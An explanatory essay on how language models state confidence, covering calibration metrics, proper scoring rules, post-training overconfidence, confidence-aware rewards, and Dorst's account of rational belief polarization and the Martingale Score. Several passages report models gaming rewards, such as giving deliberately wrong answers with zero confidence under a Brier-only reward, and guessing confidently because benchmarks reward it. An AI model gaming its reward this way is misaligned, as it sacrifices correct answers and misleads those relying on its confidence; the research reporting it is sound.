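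The usual summary of the results is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 28 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The ECE doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Average confidence minus accuracy shows a direction, but here it is only five points (78% against 73%) because the two errors partly cancel, so both figures are worth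 looking at.

### Why honest numbers score best

For training, developers need a score for each single answer, and the common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If the true hit rate is 60%, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.28, and stating 60% gives 0.24. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's honest probability gets the best expected score.

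Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, then at the same 60% hit rate the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating the calibrated 60%, 0.44 for stating 80% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Training on that penalty would push a model towards certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Models already optimise another proper rule, the logarithmic score, in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token of ordinary text. This probably explains why models fresh from pretraining (base models) tend to be well calibrated. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), they are calibrated even when differently worded answers with the same meaning are counted together.

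### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training often makes models less calibrated. In an early and much-cited case, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and that the post-trained version was markedly worse.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then grade a model's answers during training. They paired identical answers, giving one a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) and the other a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently graded the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to give higher grades to good answers with high confidence and bad answers with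 low confidence. Compared with ordinary training, using it to train one small model cut the ECE on a set of school maths problems by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

The pressure on language models to sound overconfident seems to have come mostly from a penalty on expressing doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices in the preference data did not favour emphatic wording either, so the raters may not have wanted bluster.

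More recent models also become less well calibrated after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. On average, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The ECE of the smaller Gemma 3 model rose from 0.06 to 0.42, but that of the larger Llama 3.1 rose only from 0.06 to 0.11. The kind of post-training seems to matter too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of one model. The version trained only on example answers, a method that still uses the logarithmic score, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on preferences did not.

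Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how they measured confidence. This difference can be defended as rational, although it looks incoherent because the question and the answer are the same. If a model is usually right, the fact that it gave an answer is some evidence for that answer. But the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own, so three out of four of its supposed answers were wrong, and a model that relied on its usual record was bound to do badly. The extra confidence may be less excessive for answers the model really chose.

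### Whether models show a hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were therefore over-calibrated, although the size of the gap depends on the mix of questions. Giving each of the six sets equal weight yields 80% against 73%, and the sets differ a great deal:

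| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ (science) | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT reading passages | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

(For HaluEval, accuracy means the share of supplied answers that were correct.)

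The models therefore show the hard-easy effect, which also appears when people take quizzes. The effect alone proves little, because even a perfect reasoner shows it when scores depend partly on luck.

LifeEval, a test the researchers designed, removes luck from the scoring. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared the stated probability with the actual one, which they calculated from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

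Bad luck cannot explain those figures, and the difficulty is clear from the question. A guess within one year covers only three possible ages, so a one-in-three chance is far too high for most people. It is fair to call the models overconfident here, and not just over-calibrated.

The fault was much smaller in the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, they averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Some reasoning models appeared to be recalling the life tables, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which clearly did so in only one of 751 answers, still had an ECE of just 0.04. Its good calibration did not carry over to the LSAT puzzles, where it was 81% confident and got 42% right.

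### Exams that reward guessing

Common benchmarks also reward models for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that such guesses persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

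A model that guesses under these rules is doing what a sensible student would do, so the fault lies in the marking. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

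The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 60% sure gains on average by answering at the 50% threshold, but at 75% it would lose an average of 0.6 points and should abstain. The test has to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the use, and a model can't adapt to an unstated penalty.

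### Putting confidence into the reward

Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward has the same flaw as the exams. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracted the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

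Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't increase its expected reward by choosing a worse answer to make its confidence easier to judge.

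A model rewarded only on its Brier score, and not for correctness, can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. A small model trained for correctness alone solved 95% of the easy problems in a maths set, but when trained on the Brier score alone it solved almost none.

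The weight of the Brier penalty also matters. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on hard questions a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. On one set of reading questions, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Some models had learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is at least honest but loses answers that would sometimes have been right.

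The Brier reward and the exam penalty are closely related. Stating 70% confidence is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the correctness-plus-Brier reward by averaging over these thresholds, and Tan and colleagues proved a general version of the result. Weighting the exam score at each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and adding up the results gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

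Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a model with seven billion parameters, using questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

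| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, simple probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

(The probe and the second model learn to predict whether the first model's answer is right.)

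Adding the Brier term to the reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced the expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Later work has tried to get more informative confidence scores. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed that models trained in this way still use only a handful of percentages, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. They set aside two tokens for high and low confidence and train the relative probability of the two, which can take any value between 0 and 1. This improved calibration and accuracy in their tests on maths and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also draws on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

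### Does a rational defence count against the objective?

Dorst's work on human quizzes seems to undermine the case for training models to state calibrated confidence. If a rational person can be far too confident on a hard quiz, penalizing miscalibration will sometimes penalize a model that reasoned well.

Calibration training will penalize rational answers, but usually not in a way that teaches the model to reason badly. Dorst's urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone who gives heads a 60% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.16 per toss if the coin drawn has two heads and 0.36 if it has two tails. The penalty on any one draw is partly luck, but over many draws it averages 0.24, and no other fixed forecast does better. The long-run incentive is therefore to state the rational credence. Training could still teach bad reasoning if the training set amounts to a single draw,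 such as thousands of questions on one subject where a normally reliable clue happens to fail. A model trained on that set would learn to distrust the clue everywhere.

A poor record is also evidence. The pupil with the outdated textbook may rationally start out 90% confident, but she can't rationally remain that confident once she learns that only 70% of her answers are right. Training on outcomes gives a model similar evidence. After enough of this training, continued 90% confidence would be hard to defend, even if it was reasonable at first.

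The main reply, though, is that developers want reliable confidence estimates whatever they conclude about rationality. A thermometer that reads two degrees high needs adjusting even though its error is not a fault of reasoning. Fan and colleagues point out that many systems use stated confidence to decide what happens to an answer, so a confident mistake gets past the filters meant to catch it. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes one such system, in which a small model and a large one share the work. If the small model is overconfident, it will answer questions it should have passed to the large one.

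Developers can get better-calibrated confidence estimates without changing how the model reasons. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the second model reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.07 while the first model's answers stayed the same. Nobody had to decide whether the first model had been irrational. The corrected report is enough for someone who has to act on it, though a critic could say that it leaves the underlying credence unchanged, if a model has such a thing.

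This argument justifies calibration training because the target is whether the answers are true. It doesn't justify training a model to answer "farmer" just to follow a textbook rule, since that answer may well be less accurate. The argument is also weak where nobody can check the answers. A model can learn from its record on maths problems, but no comparable record exists for disputed questions in ethics, and an answer key written by people would reopen the disagreement about norms.

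The choice of reward also depends on how the model will be used, so accuracy and a theory of rational credence can't always settle it. A hospital may fear a confident mistake more than needless doubt, while someone brainstorming may not. Tan and colleagues constructed a range of proper rewards that all favour stating honest confidence but penalise errors in one direction more than the other. In most of their experiments, the trained models leaned in the direction the reward implied.

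### What a good calibration score can hide

Whether a model is calibrated depends on which questions it is asked. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and is right on 70% of medical questions and 90% of geography questions. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two, but a doctor who asks it only medical questions would find it overconfident by ten points. Adding more geography questions to the test would make the model look underconfident, even if it answered every question the same way as before.

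A model can also score well by stating its average success rate every time. If it is right 62% of the time and always gives 62% as its confidence, its ECE is zero, but that number doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The simple probe in the table comes close to this, with an ECE of only 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55.

The Brier score rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, but a large improvement in it can come mostly from matching average confidence to average accuracy. Damani and colleagues reduced the Brier score on their training task from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.24, so most of the gain required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model had learned to distinguish them to some degree.

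That learning carried over only partly to new subjects. On the six other tests, the ECE was 0.21, about half that of the base model but seven times that on the training task. The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers. The total was close to 100% on the training task, as it should be, but often higher on unfamiliar tests, which is incoherent whichever answer is right.

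## Belief polarization and ambiguous evidence

Belief polarization, in which people's opinions move further apart, raises the question of how credences should change in response to new evidence. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979) showed college students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing. By the end, supporters on average reported being more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents more against it.

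The standard account treats belief polarization as a plain error. Evidence that points both ways should leave people where they were or bring them closer together, but people accept evidence for their own side at face value and look hard for faults in the rest. Psychologists call this biased assimilation and treat it as a form of confirmation bias.

Belief polarization is less common than its fame suggests. Lord and colleagues found it in people's own reports of how their views had changed, as did Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993). But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence infrequently moves people from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

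Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, updated the original materials and gave nearly 700 supporters and opponents two studies each. Chance decided whether a person's two studies favoured deterrence, counted against it, were inconclusive or disagreed. Compared with two studies against deterrence, two in favour raised belief in it by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. Opponents who read one study on each side ended up about 0.3 points more inclined to believe in deterrence than opponents who read two inconclusive ones. Polarization would have pushed them the other way. (The paper's *Errata* correct some participant counts and estimates but change no conclusions.)

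Velez and Liu point out in *Confronting Core Issues* that we know much less about how people respond to evidence against their most deeply held views, where polarization seems most likely. Having people read two studies in one sitting is also a poor way to test slow changes in belief. Over years, people's politics tend to drift towards those of the people around them, and they can often predict this. The philosophical dispute is mostly about this gradual, predictable drift.

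### How the same evidence can divide two Bayesians

Even perfect Bayesians can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two doctors, Ann and Bill, are treating a patient with a new drug. Ann is 60% confident that it is working, and Bill is 40% confident. Ann believes the drug causes a fever as it kills the infection, so she expects a fever in 80% of cases where the drug works and 20% where it fails. Bill believes a fever usually means the infection is getting worse, so he expects one in 30% of cases where the drug works and 60% where it fails. The patient develops a fever. By Bayes' rule, Ann's credence rises to 86% and Bill's falls to 25%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 61, although neither made a mistake in reasoning.

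Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that Bayesians who disagree about causes can polarize in this way, and Henderson and Gebharter (2021) showed the same for Bayesians who disagree about how reliable a source is. The two camps in the death-penalty experiment may likewise have disagreed about which researchers to trust.

But neither doctor can predict which way their own credence will move. Ann thinks there is a 56% chance of a fever. A fever would raise her credence to 86%, and no fever would lower it to 27%. Her average future credence is therefore 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% = 60%, the same as her current credence. A nurse who had already read the thermometer, however, could predict how both doctors' credences would move.

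Philosophers call this requirement Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. A person's present credence must equal the average credence that they expect to be rational after learning more:

P(q) = E[P̃(q)] = Σ P(P̃(q) = t) × t

Here q is a claim, P is the rational credence now, P̃ is the rational credence later, and the sum runs over every value t that the later credence might take. Anyone who plans to update by conditioning on the answer to some question will satisfy the equation, so researchers can also use it to score language models. It applies only to changes that will be rational, so someone who expects to feel confident about driving home after six drinks has no reason to be confident now.

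In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that people often foresee changes in their own opinions. In 1961, for example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He was undecided about whether philosophers can separate statements that are true by their meaning alone from statements that are true because of the facts. Most students at Oxford thought they could and most at Harvard did not, so he could predict from his choice of university which view he would come to hold, even though that choice was not evidence for either view.

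Either such changes of mind are irrational, or rationality does not always require Reflection. Dorst defends the second option, partly because he finds the first hard to accept. He could have predicted his own views on gun control from where he went to university, and he thinks it incoherent to believe both that guns make people less safe and that this belief is irrational for him. That explains why someone might want to show that such changes of mind are rational, but it is not evidence that they are.

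### What ambiguity makes possible

Dorst's defence depends on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that makes it rational to be unsure how confident one should be. Standard Bayesian models rule it out by assuming that a rational person can always tell exactly what they have learned, and so which credence it supports.

Without Reflection, Dorst needs another test of whether a change in credence is rational, and he uses the value of evidence. An update passes if, beforehand, the person would be at least as happy to leave any decision to their later self as to make it right away. In earlier work, he and four colleagues showed that this is equivalent to two other common standards. One is that the person expects the update to leave them at least as accurate as before, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The other is that nobody can devise a fixed set of bets, some offered before the update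 and some after, on which the person is certain to lose.

He then proves two theorems. If the evidence is unambiguous, an update passes the value test exactly when it satisfies Reflection, so a person who foresees a drift in their credences should expect it to harm their accuracy or decisions. If the evidence may be ambiguous and the update passes the test from some starting point, then it passes from infinitely many starting points where Reflection fails. Ambiguity is therefore necessary for a foreseeable rational drift, and it makes such a drift possible, though not from every starting point.

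In the simplest example, a person is in one of two equally likely situations, a good one or a bad one. If it is good, they become certain that it is. If it is bad, they notice nothing and stay at 50%. Their credence in "good" therefore starts at 50% but averages 75% after the update. Yet the update never makes them less accurate, and half the time it makes them certain of the truth. A standard Bayesian will object that noticing nothing is informative, since it happens only in the bad situation. Dorst answers that this assumes people can always tell when they have learned nothing.

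### A word search with numbers

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to form an English word. (P_A_ET can become "planet", but P_G_ER has no solution.) She gets a puzzle with a solution if a fair coin lands heads, and one without a solution if it lands tails. Her credence in heads therefore equals her credence that a solution exists, and it starts at 50%.

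Suppose Haley finds half of the solutions that exist. Then a quarter of all puzzles have a solution that she finds, a quarter have one that she misses, and half have none. If a standard Bayesian learns only that the search failed, the new credence is:

P(solution | not found) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

Dorst adds that strings with a solution tend to look more like words. Haley is sensitive to this, but she can't be sure whether the string in front of her looks that way. In his simplified model, it is rational for her to have a credence of 2/3 that there is a solution when she has missed one, and 1/3 when there is none, without being certain which credence is right.

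| Case | Chance | Standard credence | Credence with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Solution missed | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Solution found | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average credence | | 1/2 | 7/12 (58%) |
| Average Brier penalty | | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The standard Bayesian's credences average exactly 50%, as Reflection requires. Haley's average 58%, and she can work this out before she sees any puzzles. Yet she is more accurate. Her average Brier penalty is half the standard Bayesian's 0.167, and staying at 50% would give her 0.25. Her credence always moves towards the truth, but it moves further when there is a solution (33 points on average) than when there is none (17 points).

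### Many small steps

Suppose Haley now gets 1,000 coins, each with its own puzzle. Her credences in heads will average about 58%, so she will expect roughly 583 heads and be almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She can predict this at the start, when her credence in that claim is about 50%. Thomas, whose puzzles have a solution when the coin lands tails, will become almost certain of the opposite. Learning that they disagree won't change either one's mind, because each expected the other to reach that view. They could reduce their disagreement by comparing the words they found, but few people can remember every small piece of evidence behind a broad opinion.

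Dorst draws a parallel with his own life. He went to a liberal university and became better at spotting evidence against the claim that guns make people safer, while a friend who stayed in a conservative town became better at spotting evidence for it. They may often agree about an individual shooting or case of self-defence and still disagree about whether guns make people safer.

This long-run result requires a weaker standard than the full value of evidence. Dorst proves that if every update met the full standard, the series as a whole would too. But the series can't meet it, because if Haley trusted her final opinion and thought she had a 90% chance of ending up at least 90% confident, she would already have to be at least 81% confident. He therefore requires each update to be valuable only for the questions a person should care about, which here are how the coins landed and how the searches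 went.

He also supposes that Haley forgets the letters after each puzzle. Before she forgets them, she may wonder whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Afterwards she has nothing to check it against, so the best she can do is keep it. Since she no longer has that doubt, the next puzzle again looks worth doing.

Haley's average Brier penalty over the 1,000 individual coins drops from 0.25 to about 0.083. But on the larger question of whether more than half landed heads, her expected penalty rises from 0.25 to about 0.5, because she is almost certain of something that is true only about half the time.

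### What the experiment found

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person saw evidence about four coin tosses. Some did word searches, where a solution meant heads for about half of them and tails for the rest. Others saw a marble drawn from an urn, which held one black and one coloured marble if the coin landed one way and two coloured marbles if it landed the other.

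The urn example shows the difference between ambiguous evidence and evidence that is merely weak. A black marble settles the question, and a coloured one should lower a credence of 1/2 to 1/3, just as a failed search does for the standard Bayesian. The coloured marble is weak evidence, but it is unambiguous to anyone who knows what the urns contain.

| Evidence | Average credence in heads when the clear signal meant heads | When it meant tails | Gap (points) |
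|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 |
| Urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 |

(The clear signal is a solution found or a black marble.)

People's opinions diverged much more with word searches than with urns, and statistically significant results supported five of Dorst's six main preregistered predictions. It is less clear that ambiguity caused the divergence. In his model, people who miss a solution should be 67% confident that one exists, compared with 33% for people who had nothing to find. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% when there was a solution and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that was not significant.

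Dorst noticed that many people who claimed to have found a word were not very confident, so he tried counting everyone below 100% as not having found one. The averages were then 52% and 45%, and the difference became significant. However, if someone found the word and answered 95%, this method also counts them as having missed it. Such people would raise the first average even if the model were wrong.

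A simpler explanation is that people underestimate how good they are at these puzzles. Suppose Haley finds half of the solutions but thinks she finds only a quarter. After a failed search, her credence that there is a solution would drop to 3/7, and her credences would average 57% even without ambiguity. People in the urn groups knew what the urns contained, so they had no success rate to misjudge. An experimenter could test this explanation by letting people practise with feedback until they knew their own rate. If their credences still drifted, Dorst's explanation would be much more convincing.

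The experiment also gives little sign that individuals became more accurate. Dorst calculates that the squared error of each word-search group's average credences fell from about 0.25 to 0.17. But individual answers varied so widely that, based on the means and standard deviations he reports, their average squared error was about 0.25 in both groups, no better than leaving every answer at 50%. The searches did give people information, since they were more confident when a solution existed, but the noise in their answers cancelled out the gain. Dorst's proof that such updates improve accuracy applies to rational credences, and he expects people's actual credences to follow those only roughly.

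### From puzzles to politics

Finding a flaw in a study, like finding a word in a puzzle, is clear evidence that there is one, but a failed search is ambiguous because the searcher may have missed something. Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that it is reasonable to spend more time on studies that surprise us, and that people who do so will find more flaws in the other side's studies and may rationally grow more confident in their own view. But he thought this growth in confidence was rational only if they were unaware of being selective. Someone who knows they examine opposing studies more closely should expect to find more flaws in them. And if they search an opposing study carefully and find nothing wrong, that should count in its favour.

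Dorst thinks that, because evidence can be ambiguous, the defence also covers people who know they are selective. In his first simulation, two groups began with a credence of 50% in a claim. At each step, every agent examined whichever of two studies it expected to do more for its accuracy. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. With 100 agents in each group, their average credences ended at 60% and 39%. Trying to be accurate led the agents to examine the studies in which they were most likely to find a flaw.

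The second simulation concerns group polarization, the tendency of people who talk mainly to others on their own side to become more extreme. Dorst suggests that the asymmetry here is between good and bad arguments, with people recognizing a valid argument more easily than they notice that an invalid one fails. For example, "Whenever Jack has a gun, it's a weekend. It was Monday, so he didn't have it" is valid. "Every weekend, Jack has a gun. It was Monday, so he didn't have it" is invalid, because Jack may have a gun on weekdays too.

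Suppose an argument for a claim is equally likely to be good or bad, and the claim is 60% likely to be true if the argument is good and 40% likely if the argument is bad. Hearing a good argument raises a listener's credence that it is good from 50% to 90%, while hearing a bad one lowers that credence only to 40%. The listener's credence in the claim therefore rises from 50% to an average of 53%. In a simulation, agents who heard 100 arguments for a claim ended with an average credence of 65%, and those who heard 100 against it ended at 33%.

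Dorst then let some agents search every argument for flaws. All the arguments favoured the claim, and agents who never searched again averaged 65%.

| How often searchers find a flaw that exists | Average final credence |
|---|---|
| Never | 64.5% |
| Sometimes, with little added ambiguity | 55.1% |
| Sometimes, with more added ambiguity | 46.3% |
| Always | 50.3% |

Searching that sometimes fails can thus weaken or even reverse the pull of one-sided arguments, but the ambiguity disappears completely only if the search never fails.

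These simulations show what would follow from the asymmetries Dorst puts into them. He cites some evidence from reasoning studies that people are worse at spotting fallacies than at recognizing valid arguments, but it is unclear whether this holds for political arguments. A skilled speaker may make a bad argument look clear, and a good argument about tax policy may be hard to follow. Dorst calls this part of his account speculative, and concludes only that real polarization might be rational.

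### Objections

Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, agrees that polarization is often rational but doubts that Dorst's account fits cases where people search studies for flaws. The account requires evidence for a person's existing view to be clear and evidence against it to be ambiguous. Westfall replies that finding a flaw is clear evidence against a study, while finding none is ambiguous evidence in its favour, which seems to be the reverse of what the account requires. But people mostly search for flaws in studies they disagree with. When a supporter of gun control finds a flaw in a study that opposes it, the clear evidence favours the supporter's existing view, as the account requires. Westfall's objection is stronger when people examine studies that support their own view.

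Westfall prefers to defend Kelly's simpler argument against Emily McWilliams's 2019 criticism. McWilliams argued that a flaw counts as part of a person's evidence if they could have seen it by thinking further and merely lacked the motivation. A lazy reader would then not be entitled to extra confidence from studies that support their view. Westfall answers that if every overlooked flaw counted, however subtle, hardly anyone's beliefs would be justified. A fair standard has to allow for people's limited time, though it can still require a minimum of care with studies they agree with.

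*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defends the standard Bayesian view by re-examining what Haley observes. In Dorst's model, a string is word-like exactly when it has a solution, so if she could observe that it is word-like, she would know it has a solution. Instead, she only has the impression that it looks like a word. She can have credences about how often she gets that impression with and without a solution, and update on it by Bayes' rule. If she does, her average future credence is 50% again. The post's author accepts that people can't keep track of so many credences and that their opinions may drift as Dorst describes, but on this view the drift is evidence that their reasoning has fallen short.

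Dorst's paper partly answers this. The remedy assumes that Haley can always tell for certain which impression she had, and Dorst denies that people can. An ideal reasoner with perfect access to its own impressions would satisfy Reflection. The disagreement is then about whether someone without that access can be fully rational or has only made the best of a limitation, as in resource rationality.

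A reader of the post suggested a way to make a sure profit from Dorst. Before the search, the reader would pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on heads, and would also get the right to buy a $1 ticket on tails after the search, at the lower price Dorst would expect to put on it by then. One of the tickets is certain to pay, and together they cost less than a dollar. Haley can refuse this deal because the tails ticket has a 50% chance of paying, so it is worth 50 cents to her now, whatever she expects to think later. But by refusing, she admits that she expects her later prices to be too low on average.

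Haley is more vulnerable to losses if someone trades with her after each search. Suppose the trader always offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, at a price equal to her credence in heads, which she should consider fair. She would pay an average of 58 cents for tickets that return an average of 50 cents, losing about $83 over 1,000 coins. This doesn't contradict Dorst's proof, which covers only bets whose terms are fixed in advance. If every ticket cost 50 cents, Haley would buy one only when her credence was above 1/2. In the model, that happens only when the coin has landed heads, so she would never lose money.

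The long-run drift is the hardest part to defend. Dorst concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate without selective scrutiny. He conjectures that the drift would disappear if each update had to be valuable both for how the coins landed and for which credences about them are rational. He doesn't think this undermines his defence, since a person who cares only about the coins can't be faulted for taking a step that should improve their view of the coins.

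That seems right for someone who takes each step without seeing where the series leads, but Haley does see it. She knew beforehand that her average credence would rise to about 58% even if exactly half of the coins landed heads, so the rise gives her no reason to think that more than half did. She could keep her original 50% on the overall question and still use her hunches about particular coins. Her credences would then be incoherent, because an average credence of 58% across independent coins implies near-certainty that most landed heads. But her expected penalty on the overall question would be half as large. Someone who foresees the drift therefore has to choose between coherence and accuracy, and it is hard to see why she should choose coherence.

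### A searcher that knows its own success rate

Knowing one's success rate does not by itself remove the ambiguity. In the model, Haley knows that she finds half of the solutions, and the agents in the simulations know how likely they are to find each flaw, yet their beliefs still drift. Haley can work out from her success rate that a third of her failed searches involve puzzles that have a solution, but not whether the string in front of her looks enough like a word that she should put the chance of a solution above 1/3.

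She would learn more from a log of her credences. After failed searches they average 4/9, or 44%, although only a third of those puzzles have a solution. She could correct this by using 1/3 after every failure, but that would ignore her hunches and double her average penalty, from 0.083 back to 0.167. She would do better to check how often puzzles have a solution at each credence she gives. In Dorst's simplified model, there is always a solution when she says 2/3 and never when she says 1/3, so she could replace those answers with 100% and 0%. Real hunches are far less reliable, but the same method works for them. The average of calibrated credences must equal the overall share of true claims. Half of the puzzles have a solution, so her calibrated credences would average 50% and no longer drift.

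For this, Haley needs to know only what she said and how often it was right, not which credence was rational. In effect, the log gives her the credences about her own impressions that the LessWrong post calls for.

Few people keep such a log, but a developer can keep one for an AI system. The developer can have a language model search thousands of programs for bugs the developer has planted, and state after each search how confident it is that a bug is present. The developer can then correct the model's stated confidence, including after failed searches. Dorst's defence hardly applies to a model corrected in this way when it searches similar programs. The developer is also like someone choosing a policy for a whole lifetime, and Dorst himself would advise that person against selective scrutiny.

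The method fails where nobody knows which flaws the model missed, as with published research on gun control, and a success rate measured on bugs may not carry over to such research. The developer can still control where the model looks. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased did not prevent biased assimilation, but getting them to examine both sides equally did. A model that searches both sides equally hard, and is equally good at finding flaws on each, will still misjudge some studies, but its errors should roughly cancel.

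## Bayesian updating as a test and a training target

Reflection suggests a way to check someone's reasoning without an answer key. If their credences tend to move in a direction predictable from where they started, either the starting credences or the reasoning that followed is probably faulty. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test language models for belief entrenchment, its term for a tendency to reason towards whatever one already thinks, which is closely related to confirmation bias.

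### The Martingale Score

The test treats a model's written reasoning as a series of credences. For each step, the researchers take the credence before it and the change it produced, and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If it is zero, the starting credence does not help predict the change. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. With a slope of 0.1, for example, the average change for claims that start at 80% is six percentage points higher than for claims that start at 20%.

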